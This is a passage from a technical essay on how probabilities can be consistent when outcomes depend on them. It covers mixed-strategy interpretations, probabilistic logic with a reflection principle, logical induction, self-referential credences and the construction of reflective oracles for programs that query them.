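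The traditional answer, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is that randomising conceals a player's choice from an opponent. Suppose the second player in matching pennies has some chance, however small, of discovering the first player's odds. If the first player chooses heads with probability 0.7, an opponent who finds out will always choose tails, and the first player will win only 30% of the time. A fair coin wins half the time even if the opponent discovers the odds, so it is strictly better than any other choice of odds.

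This reasoning suits direct competition better than games in which players want to coordinate, and so have reason to reveal their choices, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) points out. In *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, Reny and Robson develop a wider theory of two-person games, in which players hold different private estimates of how likely an opponent is to find out their strategy. They show that the equilibria of such a game approximate the usual mixed ones in all but exceptional cases.

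### Purification by private inclinations

John Harsanyi proposed in 1973 that players may only appear to randomise. In his model, small influences on each player's payoffs, such as moods, determine the player's choice, and the other players cannot observe them. If each player's payoffs vary independently and continuously in this way, the game has equilibria in pure strategies, and these converge to the mixed equilibrium as the variations shrink. This result, known as *purification* and summarised in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008), holds for almost all mixed equilibria.

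Suppose that in matching pennies for one dollar, each player also gets a private pleasure from showing heads, equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 10 cents. In equilibrium, the first player shows heads if this pleasure is worth more than about 4.7 cents, and the second if it is worth more than about 5.2 cents. Neither player randomises, and each has a definite reason for their choice, except in the rare case where the pleasure is exactly at the cut-off. To an observer, the first player shows heads with probability 0.526 and the second with probability 0.476. If the pleasure ranges only from 0 to 1 cent, the probabilities become 0.5025 and 0.4975.

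Purification produces the ramp in the flood example. Suppose the mayor's threshold varies unpredictably from day to day, evenly between 0.59 and 0.61. The chance that the mayor puts up the barriers then rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the forecast rises from 0.59 to 0.61. The agency publishes 0.5981, and the barriers stay in storage with probability 0.596. The mayor only compares the forecast with that day's threshold, without choosing any odds.

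Harsanyi's account explains why players who do not care about the odds might still produce them, but not how they come to expect the right behaviour from each other. The cut-off of 4.7 cents is best only if the second player shows heads with probability 0.476, and the first player has to know that. Similarly, the agency has to know how the mayor's threshold varies. The account also depends on the players having private moods, which two deterministic programs that can read each other's code lack. For them, the original puzzle returns unless some source of chance lies outside the code. Fallenstein and colleagues place that source in the oracle, whose answers supply the players' random choices.

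### Mixtures as beliefs

Another response is to interpret the probabilities as beliefs about a player's choice rather than the odds with which the player randomises. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, assume that each player chooses a definite action, and treat a mixed strategy as the other players' uncertainty about that choice. They call a player's beliefs about what the others will do a *conjecture*. On this view, a probability of 0.5 for heads means only that the opponent considers heads and tails equally likely.

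For two players, they prove that the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know that the other is rational, and know each other's conjectures, where "know" means "assign probability 1 to". Any action that the second player thinks the first might choose must be a best response to the first player's conjecture, because the second player knows the first's payoffs and conjecture and knows that the first is rational. The same holds with the players reversed. Every action that has positive probability in either conjecture is therefore a best response, which is Nash's condition for an equilibrium.

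With three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger need stronger assumptions. The conjectures must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. The players must also share a *common prior*, so that their beliefs differ only because they have received different information.

One of their examples shows how equilibrium can fail without a common prior. Rowena and Colin play matching pennies while a third player, Matt, chooses between a sure payoff of 2 and a bet that pays 3 if their coins match. If they choose independently with even odds, the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt should take the sure payoff. But Matt thinks their coins will match with probability 3/4, which makes the bet worth 2.25, so he bets. He still thinks each of them is equally likely to play heads or tails, and the other players agree, but these separate probabilities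 and his bet do not form a Nash equilibrium.

The belief reading removes the indifference objection, since nobody has to select any odds, but it does not explain how players come to know each other's conjectures. Aumann and Brandenburger suggest that a car buyer may know which statistics the salesman has about how customers bargain, and so know what he expects of her, though they do not want to make too much of the example. They say their approach describes what players do and believe without explaining why.

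The theorem also does not imply that the actions themselves will be in equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who each receive 2 if both choose one option, 1 if both choose the other, and nothing if they differ. If each thinks the other will choose the first option with probability 1/3, both options have an expected payoff of 2/3, so either choice is rational. The two may therefore choose differently and get nothing, even though their beliefs are in equilibrium.

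This matters for forecasting because r(p) is supposed to be the true probability of the event. In matching pennies, both players could be certain to show heads while each considers the other's choice a toss-up. A forecast of a 0.5 chance of a match would agree with both players' beliefs, but the match would be certain. For the forecast to be correct, something that the forecaster cannot foresee has to vary. It might be a coin, a mood, or differences within a population, since some game theorists interpret a mixed strategy as the proportions of a large group who take each action. Suppose the agency publishes 0.6 for each of a hundred similar towns, without knowing which will act. If 60 leave their barriers in storage and 40 put them up, the expected number of floods is 60 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.3 = 60, even though no town chose at random.

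## Giving probabilities to sentences that mention their own probability

Whether a sentence is true can depend on its own probability even if nobody reacts to a forecast. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is less than 0.3". G is true if its probability is less than 0.3 and false otherwise, so its response function jumps from 1 to 0 at 0.3 and has no fixed point.

Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no consistent theory strong enough for arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences. Such a definition would make it possible to write a liar sentence, which is true exactly when it is not true.

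Logicians usually respond by defining truth for one language in a richer one, or by leaving some sentences neither true nor false. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász (2013), in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, give every sentence a probability instead. In an excerpt printed in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), they object that the second response leaves a great many useful sentences undefined, and not only the paradoxical ones. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose workshop led to the paper.)

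### The reflection principle

Let P be a function that gives each sentence a probability. P is *coherent* if there is some way to draw a possible world at random so that, for every sentence φ, P(φ) is the chance that φ is true in that world. The language contains a symbol for P, so its sentences can mention probabilities. Coherence alone does not guarantee that this symbol matches P. For example, a coherent P could give probability 1 to φ and also to the sentence "P(φ) < 1".

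The obvious remedy is to require, for all fractions a and b, that

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* shows why no coherent P can meet this requirement. Let H be the sentence "the probability of H is less than 1". If P(H) is less than 1, then P assigns probability 1 to that fact, which is what H states, so P(H) = 1. If P(H) = 1, then P assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(H) is less than 1, and the requirement implies that this statement is true. Each case therefore implies the other, which is a contradiction.

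Christiano and his co-authors keep only one direction. Their *reflection principle* is that if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1. This is enough to fix the probability of G, whether the threshold is 0.3 or any other p above 0 and at most 1.

- If P(G) were above p, P would be certain that G's probability is above p. It would then be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0.
- If P(G) were below p, P would be certain that G's probability is below p. It would then be certain that G is true, so P(G) would be 1.

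Both cases are contradictory, so P(G) = p. This value causes no contradiction, because the principle covers only intervals that extend to both sides of it. If p is 0.3, P assigns probability 1 to the statement that G's probability is between 0.299 and 0.301, and does the same for any narrower interval around 0.3. But it does not assign probability 1 to the value being below 0.3, or to its being above. Yudkowsky's announcement of the result, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, describes this as about a 30% chance that the value is a tiny bit under 0.3 and a 70% chance that it is a tiny bit over.

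The formula for mixing at the threshold gives these same odds when the response jumps from 1 to 0. But nothing here is random, whereas the town in the flood example drew lots, and anyone outside the system who learns that P(G) is exactly 0.3 can conclude that G is false. The value 0.3 is therefore correct only relative to the imprecise information P has about itself, much as two players' beliefs can be in equilibrium when their actions are not.

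### Why such a function exists

P has to satisfy the reflection principle for infinitely many sentences at once, so the proof uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem. For each coherent P, let F(P) be the set of coherent functions that assign probability 1 to every true statement of the form "a < P(φ) < b". If P belongs to F(P), then P satisfies the reflection principle.

F(P) is not empty, because the background theory does not mention the new symbol, so the symbol can be interpreted as P. It is convex, because if two functions give a statement probability 1, so does any average of them. F has a closed graph because the inequalities are strict. Suppose that functions Pₙ converge to P, and that functions Qₙ, each in F(Pₙ), converge to Q. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then so does Pₙ(φ) for all large enough n. Those Qₙ therefore give "a < P(φ) < b" probability 1,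 and so does their limit Q. This would fail for a condition such as "at least 0.3", because numbers can converge to 0.3 while all staying below it.

### Limits of the result

P cannot assign probability 1 to the statement that it obeys the reflection principle. Suppose it did, and also assigned probability 1 to its own coherence. Together, these statements imply that if H had a probability below 1, P would assign probability 1 to that fact and therefore to H, which is a contradiction. They therefore imply that H's probability is 1 and that H is false, so P(H) would be 0. But the argument for G, with p = 1, shows that P(H) = 1.

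No program can compute P either, although Yudkowsky says only that the proof does not show how to compute it. The impossibility follows from coherence, which requires P to give probability 1 to every sentence that the background theory proves and 0 to every sentence that it refutes. A program that could calculate P even to within 0.1 would separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no program can do for a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic.

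The third limit concerns *countable additivity*, a standard law of probability which implies that if each statement in an infinite list has probability 1, then so does the claim that they are all true. P assigns probability 1 to H, and therefore to the statement that H's probability is below 1. By the reflection principle, P also assigns probability 1 to the statements that H's probability is above 0.9, above 0.99, and so on. By countable additivity, P assigns probability 1 to all these statements being true together, but no ordinary number is below 1 and above every fraction below 1. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that P must assign probability 0 to the set of all worlds in which probabilities are ordinary numbers. The same post constructs a measure that avoids this and still satisfies a version of the reflection principle, but the measure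 is only finitely additive.

### Prices that converge on the threshold

Garrabrant and colleagues, in *Logical Induction* (2016), accept approximate answers so that an algorithm can compute them. Each day the algorithm sets prices for shares in logical sentences, and a share pays $1 if its sentence is true. The algorithm is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount.

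For each day n, let the nth sentence be "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the day-n price of the nth sentence converges to 80 cents as n grows. If that price were 75 cents or less on infinitely many days, a trader who bought a share each time would gain at least 25 cents per share, because the low price makes the sentence true. If it were 85 cents or more on infinitely many days, a trader who sold a share each time would keep at least 85 cents per share, because the sentence would be false. Either trader would make unlimited profits. The same argument works for any fixed distance from 80 cents, so the price must eventually stay within that distance.

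A trader who could switch from buying to selling at exactly 80 cents would profit at every price. The definition excludes such traders by requiring orders to vary continuously with the price. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that this continuity lets the algorithm use Brouwer's theorem to find a price at which the orders approximately balance. The orders act like the steep ramp in the flood example, and the price settles somewhere on the ramp.

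The algorithm does not need to randomise. That day's sentence says that its own price is below 80 cents, so it is true if the algorithm sets the price at 79.999 cents and false if it sets it at 80.001. The outcome depends on a difference too small for a continuous trader to exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a friend who has a precise brain scanner and asks how likely you are to give this very claim a probability below 80%. Your probability ends up so close to 80% that you cannot tell whether the scanner will read it as above or below.

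Mixing at the threshold gives an exact answer, whereas a logical inductor assigns a probability that is only nearly equal to the threshold, and its accuracy is apparent over many sentences. The fraction of these sentences that are true keeps returning arbitrarily close to 0.8, but it need not converge. The theorem sets no limit on how long the probabilities can take to get close to the threshold.

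### Caie's argument for incoherent beliefs

*Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) adapts an example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Alice's insecure boss will promote her if and only if her degree of belief, or *credence*, that she will be promoted is below 0.5. If Alice knows this and knows her own credences exactly, she cannot have a coherent credence that she will be promoted. A credence below 0.5 would let her conclude that she will be promoted, which requires a credence of 1, and a credence of 0.5 or more would let her conclude that she will not be, which requires a credence of 0.

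Some assumptions weaker than exact self-knowledge also lead to contradictions. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) adds only one principle to a minimal set of axioms, which is that if a sentence has probability 1, then the claim that it has probability 1 also has probability 1. A sentence stating that its own probability is not 1 then produces a contradiction.

Michael Caie (2013) argues in *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* that rational people should sometimes violate the laws of probability. His example is a sentence, π, which states that one's credence in π is not at least 0.5. He considers a familiar defence of those laws based on accuracy. Inaccuracy is commonly measured by the Brier score, the average squared distance between credences and the truth, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. For any credences that violate the laws, some that obey them score better however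 the world turns out.

Caie objects that changing one's credence in π can also change whether π is true. Suppose someone has credence 0.5 in π and credence 1 in its negation. These credences are incoherent because they add up to 1.5, but they make π false, so the penalty is (0.25 + 0)/2 = 0.125. The coherent credences 0.25 and 0.75 would score better if the truth value of π stayed fixed, whether true or false. But adopting them would make π true and raise the penalty to 0.5625. The lowest penalty a coherent person can get is 0.25, with credence 0.5 in both sentences. Caie concludes that we should compare credences by how accurate they would be if we adopted them, which favours the incoherent credences 0.5 and 1.

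### Campbell-Moore's replies

Campbell-Moore shows that this rule has consequences that are harder to accept than incoherence about π:

- For some sentences, the best credences depend on how one measures inaccuracy. In one example, the Brier score favours credences of 0.6 in a sentence and 0.2 in its negation, while average absolute distance favours 0.5 and 0.
- The rule can require different credences in logically equivalent sentences, such as 0.5 in π and 0 in a trivial rewording of it.
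- Unless one rules out negative credences in advance, the rule can require them. The best credence in "my credence in this sentence is strictly between −0.25 and 0.5" is −0.25. The sentence is then false, and the credence misses 0 by only 0.25.
- For the sentence "my credence in this sentence is at most 0.5", the best credence is 0.5. The sentence is then true, but the person is only half confident of it, and so is unsure of a plain fact about their own credence.

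The last example is the most damaging, because one of Caie's arguments against coherence was that it conflicts with self-knowledge. Giving up coherence to follow his rule does not restore self-knowledge.

Caie could accept these results as a consequence of pursuing accuracy. Campbell-Moore instead follows Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein, who hold that credences should fit the world rather than make the world fit them. On this view, a person asks which credences would be most accurate in the world as it is, given their present credences. Someone with credence 1/3 in π knows that π is true and should prefer credence 1. But at credence 1, π is false, so credence 0 looks better, and at credence 0, π is true again. The person keeps correcting without reaching a stable credence, as a forecaster does when r jumps from 1 to 0.

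Betting leads to a similar difficulty. Someone with credence 0.5 or more in π will pay at least 50 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if π is true, but their credence makes π false and the ticket worthless. Someone with a lower credence will sell the ticket for less than 50 pence and then owe £1, because their credence makes π true. Campbell-Moore concludes that people should not use their credences as betting odds for such sentences. This avoids the loss but leaves open which credence they should have.

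### Indeterminate credences

She herself proposes letting a state of belief be a set of credence functions instead of one. Such a set is stable if the credences that look best from the standpoint of its members are exactly those members. For π, the set containing only 0 and 1 is stable, since 1 looks best from 0 and 0 looks best from 1. The set can omit the values in between, which Kakutani's theorem would require it to include, because the fixed point is the whole set. Each function in the set can still obey the laws of probability. She develops the idea in a later chapter, *Indeterminate Truth and Credences*, where she looks for states of belief that do not undermine themselves.

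A related theory in her thesis gives each sentence an interval of probabilities. It gives up more, because it no longer guarantees that every statement of the form "A or not A" has probability 1. In *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, Bowen (2021) argues that a rational person should suspend judgment about such sentences. Philosophers more often discuss suspending judgment alongside plain belief and disbelief than with numerical credences.

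The table compares the responses to a sentence that is true exactly if its own probability is below 0.5.

| Response | Value | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and co-authors | 0.5 | Exact self-knowledge and computability |
| Garrabrant and colleagues | Converges to 0.5 | An exact answer on any given day |
| Caie | 0.5, with 1 for the negation | The laws of probability |
| Campbell-Moore | The set containing 0 and 1 | A single credence |
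| Bowen | Suspended judgment | A definite opinion |

A forecaster who must publish one number can use only the first three remedies, and Caie's pair of values does not add up to 1. Alice may not need any of them. If her boss misreads her confidence by a small random amount, the jump at 0.5 becomes a steep ramp, so some credence near 0.5 is correct, and she can hold it while knowing exactly what it is. This does not work for the logicians' sentences, because their thresholds are exact by definition.

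## Building an oracle for programs that consult it

A program, like a logical sentence, can depend on an exact threshold. But a program also acts on the information it receives, so a consistent list of probabilities is not enough. It needs an oracle that it can query while running, and the oracle's answers must still be correct after the program has reacted to them. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists.

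### What the oracle must answer

A *probabilistic oracle machine* is a program that can flip coins and put questions to an outside answerer, the *oracle*. Each coin may have any rational probability of landing heads. For each question, the machine submits the text of a program M and a rational number p from 0 to 1, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability above p. M may consult the same oracle and even ask this question about itself.

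Suppose for now that M is certain to stop and output 0 or 1. An oracle O is *reflective* if it meets two conditions for every such M and every p:

- If M, running with O, outputs 1 with probability greater than p, then O always answers 1, or "above".
- If M, running with O, outputs 1 with probability less than p, then O always answers 0, or "below".

If the probability is exactly p, O may give either answer, or choose between them at random with any fixed odds. So "above" means "at least p" and "below" means "at most p". Both are true when the probability equals p, so O can randomise without giving a false answer.

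Separate calls to the oracle return independent answers, even for the same question. A table that lists the probability of "above" for every question therefore describes the oracle completely. Independence also keeps a program's random choices private. A second program that asks the oracle the liar's question gets a fresh answer, which does not reveal the answer the liar received. If the oracle drew each answer once and repeated it, the second program could predict the liar every time.

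### Three programs

Each program below contains a copy of its own text and asks the oracle one question about itself. Let a be the probability that the oracle answers "above".

The liar is a program that queries the oracle on whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above 0.5. It outputs 0 if the answer is "above" and 1 if the answer is "below". If the oracle answers "above" with probability a, the liar outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. As with any response that drops from 1 to 0 at 0.5, the only consistent probability of outputting 1 is 0.5, so every reflective oracle must give each answer with probability 0.5.

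A copier asks the same question about itself but outputs the answer unchanged, so it outputs 1 with probability a. If a is above 0.5, the oracle must always answer "above", so a is 1. If a is below 0.5, the oracle must always answer "below", so a is 0. If a is 0.5, the oracle may answer with any odds, and even odds are consistent with a being 0.5. The copier can therefore output 1 with probability 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on the oracle.

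The third program reproduces the flood example. It queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 0.6. If the answer is "above", it outputs 1 with probability 0.3, and otherwise with probability 0.8. If the oracle answers "above" with probability a, the program outputs 1 with overall probability 0.8 − 0.5a. As before, the only consistent overall probability is 0.6, so a = 0.4, the probability with which the town put up its barriers.

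The oracle's answer probabilities may have to be irrational, even though the programs' coins have rational probabilities. Suppose a program calls the oracle twice with the liar's question and outputs 0 only if both answers are "above". If each answer is "above" with probability a, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a², because the calls are independent. By the same reasoning as for the liar, this must equal 0.5, so a is 1/√2, or about 0.707.

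### Tables for every program at once

These calculations deal with one program at a time, but a program may query the oracle about a second program, which queries it about a third, which queries it about the first. The existence proof by Fallenstein and colleagues handles all such chains together. It treats every intermediate state of a program, including the contents of its memory, as a separate program, so running a program M for one step turns it into another program, N.

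The proof uses two tables, query and eval. query(M, p) is the probability that the oracle answers "above" when asked about M and p, and eval(M) is the supposed probability that M outputs 1. A set-valued map F takes a pair of tables and gives all permitted revisions of that pair. The revised query(M, p) must be 1 if eval(M) is greater than p and 0 if eval(M) is less than p, and can be any number from 0 to 1 if they are equal. The revised eval(M) depends on what M does next.

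| Next step of M | Revised eval(M) |
|---|---|
| Calculates, and becomes N | eval(N) |
| Flips a coin, and becomes N with probability c and N′ otherwise | c × eval(N) + (1 − c) × eval(N′) |
| Asks about K and p, and becomes N′ after "above" and N after "below" | a × eval(N′) + (1 − a) × eval(N), where a = query(K, p) |
| Stops with output 1 | 1 |
| Stops with output 0 | 0 |
| Stops with any other output | Any number from 0 to 1 |

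For the liar L, the rule for questions revises eval(L) to 1 − query(L, 0.5). Suppose the tables start with query(L, 0.5) = 1 and eval(L) = 0. The first revision changes the query entry to 0, because 0 is less than 0.5. The second changes eval(L) to 1, the third changes the query entry back to 1, and the fourth changes eval(L) back to 0, so repeated revision cycles through four pairs. But if both entries are 0.5, the pair is one of its own permitted revisions.

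### The fixed point

A fixed point of F is a pair of tables that is one of its own permitted revisions. The tables have infinitely many entries because there are infinitely many programs and thresholds, so the proof needs Ky Fan's 1952 infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, which has the familiar conditions.

The set of all pairs of tables is convex, because averaging two tables entry by entry gives another table with entries from 0 to 1. It is also compact if a sequence of tables counts as converging when each entry converges. This follows from Tychonoff's theorem that any product of compact sets is compact. F always permits at least one revision, and the permitted revisions form a convex set because each rule either fixes an entry at one number or allows the whole interval from 0 to 1.

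The remaining condition is that F has a closed graph, so when a sequence of tables and their permitted revisions both converge, the limit of the revisions must be permitted too. For the eval entries, this holds because the rules use only addition and multiplication, which preserve limits. For the query entries, there are three cases:

- If eval(M) is greater than p in the limit, it is also greater than p in all but finitely many of the tables. The revised query entry is 1 in all those cases, so its limit is 1, as the rule requires.
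- If eval(M) is less than p in the limit, the same argument shows that the revised query entry converges to 0.
- If eval(M) equals p in the limit, every number from 0 to 1 is permitted, so there is nothing to check.

As in the proof for sentences, the check succeeds because the inequalities are strict. If the rule required "above" whenever eval(M) was at least p, the check would fail when eval(M) approached p from below. The oracle would also have to answer "above" to the liar's question if eval of the liar were exactly 0.5. The liar would then always output 0, so no consistent answer would remain.

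This check can use sequences only because the tables have countably many entries. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) fills in this detail.

Fan's theorem now gives a fixed point, and its query table defines the oracle. It remains to show that eval(M) is the true probability that M outputs 1. For any number of steps T, eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within T steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that M outputs 0 within T steps. For T = 0, these bounds are 0 and 1. If they hold for T steps, they also hold for T + 1, because eval(M) and the true probabilities are averages over the possible next states with the same weights. When M is certain to stop, both bounds converge to the true probability as T grows, so eval(M) equals it. The rules for query are then exactly the two conditions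 for a reflective oracle.

The theorem is slightly stronger than this. If we fix the answers to any set of questions in advance, there is still an oracle that gives those answers and meets the two conditions for all other questions. The copier asks only about itself, so we can fix all the answers about it in any of the three consistent ways and then fill in the rest of the table. Each of its three probabilities therefore occurs with some complete reflective oracle, and the choice of oracle determines which one the copier has.

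### Estimating one's own probability

A program can use the oracle to estimate the probability that any program, including itself, outputs 1. It does this by repeated halving, the same method that finds a consistent forecast when r is continuous. If the true probability is 0.3, the oracle answers "below" at 0.5, "above" at 0.25, "below" at 0.375 and "below" at 0.3125, so the program learns that the probability is between 0.25 and 0.3125.

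If a question uses the exact value, the oracle may answer either way, but the search still works. For the liar, a first answer of "above" leaves the range from 0.5 to 1. Every later answer is then "below", so the range shrinks towards 0.5 from above. If the first answer is "below", the range shrinks towards 0.5 from below.

Suppose a program estimates its own probability of outputting 1 with ten questions, then outputs 1 if the final range lies below 0.5 and 0 if it lies above. The program outputs 1 with probability 0.5. Its estimate is always within 0.001 of that value, but is too high in half of its runs and too low in the other half.

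A program can use the same method to find the probabilities with which the oracle itself randomises. Let B be a program that asks the oracle the third program's question and outputs the answer. B outputs 1 with probability 0.4, and another program can find this number to any accuracy by asking the oracle about B.

A program can't always find the exact probability. If it repeats a query and gets both answers, the probability must equal the threshold, because the oracle varies its answer only in that case. But if every answer is "above", the probability may be higher than the threshold, or it may equal the threshold and the oracle happened to answer "above" each time.

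No cleverer method can settle every case. Suppose some program could always determine whether a given program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5. Another program could then run this test on itself, output 1 if the result is yes, and otherwise flip a fair coin to choose between 0 and 1. This is a contradiction, because the program would always output 1 if its probability of doing so were 0.5, and would output 1 with probability 0.5 if that probability were anything else.

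Diagonalisation also rules out any oracle that reports exact probabilities. A program can query the oracle for its own probability of outputting 1, then output 1 if the reported number is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A report below 0.5 makes the true probability 1, and any other report makes it 0, so every report is wrong. Randomising the oracle's answers does not help, because each program has only one exact probability and the oracle has no second correct answer to choose.

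### Programs that may never stop

Some programs run for ever, and in general nobody can tell in advance which ones. The proof already covers them, since the two bounds on eval(M) hold whether or not M stops. The general conditions on the oracle are:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, O always answers "above".
- If M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, O always answers "below".

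Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.2, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and runs for ever with probability 0.3. The oracle must answer "above" for thresholds below 0.2 and "below" for thresholds above 0.5. Between 0.2 and 0.5, the answers depend on how the oracle treats the runs that never end. In the construction by Fallenstein and colleagues, eval(M) is some number in this range, such as 0.3, and the oracle switches from "above" to "below" there. It therefore treats M as a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.7. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) instead lets the oracle randomise anywhere in the range. A search by repeated halving can then reach different values on different runs, so the paper uses their average.

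A program can imitate this completed version of M without ever running M, and so without risk of getting stuck. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, give the following method:

1. Begin with a threshold of 0.5.
2. Ask the oracle about M at the current threshold, and flip a fair coin.
3. If the coin lands heads, output the oracle's answer and stop. If it lands tails, move to the next threshold in the halving search and return to step 2.

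If the oracle's switching point for M is 0.3, the answers are "below" at 0.5, "above" at 0.25, and then "below", "below", "above", "above" and so on. The program outputs 1 if it stops at an "above", which happens with probability 1/4 + 1/32 + 1/64 + … = 0.3. It therefore reproduces the probability exactly without determining its value. The method stops with probability 1 and takes two questions on average.

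Letting the oracle choose how to treat runs that never end would not be enough without randomisation at the threshold. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor consider an oracle that gives a definite answer about every program but must be correct only if the program stops. No such oracle can exist, because the liar would always stop and do the opposite of what the oracle predicted.

This treatment of endless runs helps with *Solomonoff induction*, which predicts a sequence by combining the predictions of all programs and giving more weight to shorter ones. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) explains why a deterministic oracle is not enough. Programs that use such an oracle can only approximate the best combined predictor's probabilities, with no guarantee of accuracy at any stage. A stronger oracle can compute those probabilities, but it also enlarges the class of programs to combine,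 and the same problem returns for the larger class. With a reflective oracle, programs can compute the next-symbol probabilities of every completed program in their own class.

### Outputs of more than one bit

*Multibit reflective oracles* (Fallenstein, 2015) extends the construction to programs that write long strings of 0s and 1s. A program can then ask the oracle whether a program's output begins with a given string with probability above p. If a program stops writing early, the eval table supplies probabilities for the missing bits as though the program had continued. Fallenstein reports that a colleague showed how to build such an oracle from one that answers only about single bits, so the multibit version is more convenient but not more powerful.

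Wyeth and colleagues allow any finite alphabet of output symbols, so a question must specify a symbol as well as a program and a threshold. For each program, the oracle has a separate switching point for each symbol, and these points must add up to 1. The rule is unnecessary with two symbols, because the probability of one determines the probability of the other. Without the rule, an oracle for three symbols could treat a program that never stops as though it output each symbol with probability 0.5, even though those probabilities add up to 1.5.

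To prove that an oracle of this kind exists, Wyeth and colleagues replace each number in the eval table with a list of probabilities that add up to 1. The set of all such lists is compact and convex, so the rest of the argument works as before.

For example, suppose a program has three possible outputs, A, B and C, and asks whether it outputs A with probability above 1/3. If the answer is "below", it outputs A, and otherwise it chooses between B and C with a fair coin. The oracle must answer "above" with probability 2/3, which gives each output probability 1/3.

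Sometimes different programs need different alphabets, as when the players in a game have different actions to choose from. Wyeth and colleagues use one oracle for all the alphabets, and the symbol in each question determines which alphabet applies. Separate oracles for each alphabet would not work, because each would have to answer questions about programs that use the others.

### Approximating the oracle by search

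The fixed-point theorem proves that a reflective oracle exists but doesn't show how to find one. Leike and colleagues show that at least one is *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce, for each entry in the oracle's table, a sequence of guesses that converges to it, with no known bound on the error at any stage. Their algorithm lists all possible questions in a fixed order and builds a table in stages.

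1. At stage k, it considers tables that cover only the first k questions. Each entry is a multiple of 1/2ᵏ.
2. It tests a table by running the programs in those questions for k steps, with the table in place of the oracle. To allow for rounding, it subtracts a small margin from the probability of each answer. If a run falls into this margin, needs more than k steps or asks a question outside the table, it counts as having no output. The test therefore never overstates the probability of either output.
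3. It rejects the table if even these understated probabilities violate one of the oracle's two conditions.
4. If a table passes, the algorithm moves to stage k + 1 and looks for a longer table that also passes, and that changes the existing entries by at most 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. If there is none, it goes back and tries a different table at an earlier stage.

Suppose the liar's question is among the first ten, and the liar finishes within ten steps. In the version by Wyeth and colleagues, the margin at stage 10 is 1/1024, so the liar's entry can only be 511/1024, 512/1024 or 513/1024. An entry of 510/1024 would make the liar output 1 with probability at least 513/1024, which is above 0.5, so the entry would have to be 1. By stage 20, the entry must be within about a millionth of 0.5.

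For other programs, the early guesses may be completely wrong. For example, a program might calculate for a million steps and then output 1. Before stage 1,000,000, the test cannot distinguish it from a program that never stops, so the algorithm may give it an entry of 0 for the question at 0.5. Once the program finishes within the allowed number of steps, the entry has to be 1. Later tables can change an entry only slightly, so the algorithm must go back many stages and start again from there.

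The search can always find a table that passes the test, because rounding the entries of a true reflective oracle gives one at every stage. The rounded table passes because the test underestimates the probabilities. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the algorithm can return to any given stage only finitely often. The entries therefore converge, and their limit is a reflective oracle. If a program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the test's underestimate also exceeds p at every late enough stage, and the test then forces the entry to be 1. Leike and colleagues call this proof constructive, but it still relies on the fixed-point theorem to guarantee that there is a reflective oracle to round.

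Not every reflective oracle is limit-computable. For a program that never stops, the two conditions allow the oracle any answer, so its answers about such programs can encode any infinite list of probabilities. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that any probability distribution over infinite sequences is computable with some reflective oracle, although no single oracle makes all of them computable. A reflective oracle could also encode a list of which ordinary programs stop.

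### Why no program can take the oracle's place

A program can pass on the oracle's answers by consulting it. Suppose instead that an ordinary program, which can flip coins but has no oracle, answered every question as a reflective oracle would. Another program could then calculate the probability of each answer to within 1/3 by working through the possible coin flips.

Let D be a program that uses this method to calculate the probability of "above" for the question about D itself at 0.5. D outputs 0 if the result is above 0.5, and 1 otherwise. The calculation involves no chance, so D's probability of outputting 1 is either 0 or 1. The answer about D must therefore be certain, and an accuracy of 1/3 is enough to identify it. D then does the opposite, so the answer is wrong.

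The liar does not cause this problem because it queries the oracle and receives a random answer, whereas D calculates the odds without drawing an answer. If D instead used the oracle to estimate the odds, it would behave like the liar. Its estimate would be slightly above 0.5 in half of its runs and slightly below in the other half, so D would output 1 with probability 0.5.

Leike and colleagues use a similar argument to show that no single method can turn every reflective oracle into a halting oracle. A program with a halting oracle can compute a limit-computable table to any accuracy, by checking whether later guesses ever move away from the current one. If the method worked with the oracle that their search produces, a program could therefore calculate that oracle's odds without drawing a random answer, and contradict it as D does. An obvious attempt at such a method is to query the oracle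 about a program H that runs an ordinary program G and outputs 1 if G stops. If G stops, the oracle must answer "above" for H at 0.5, but it may also answer "above" if G runs for ever, so that answer doesn't establish that G stops.

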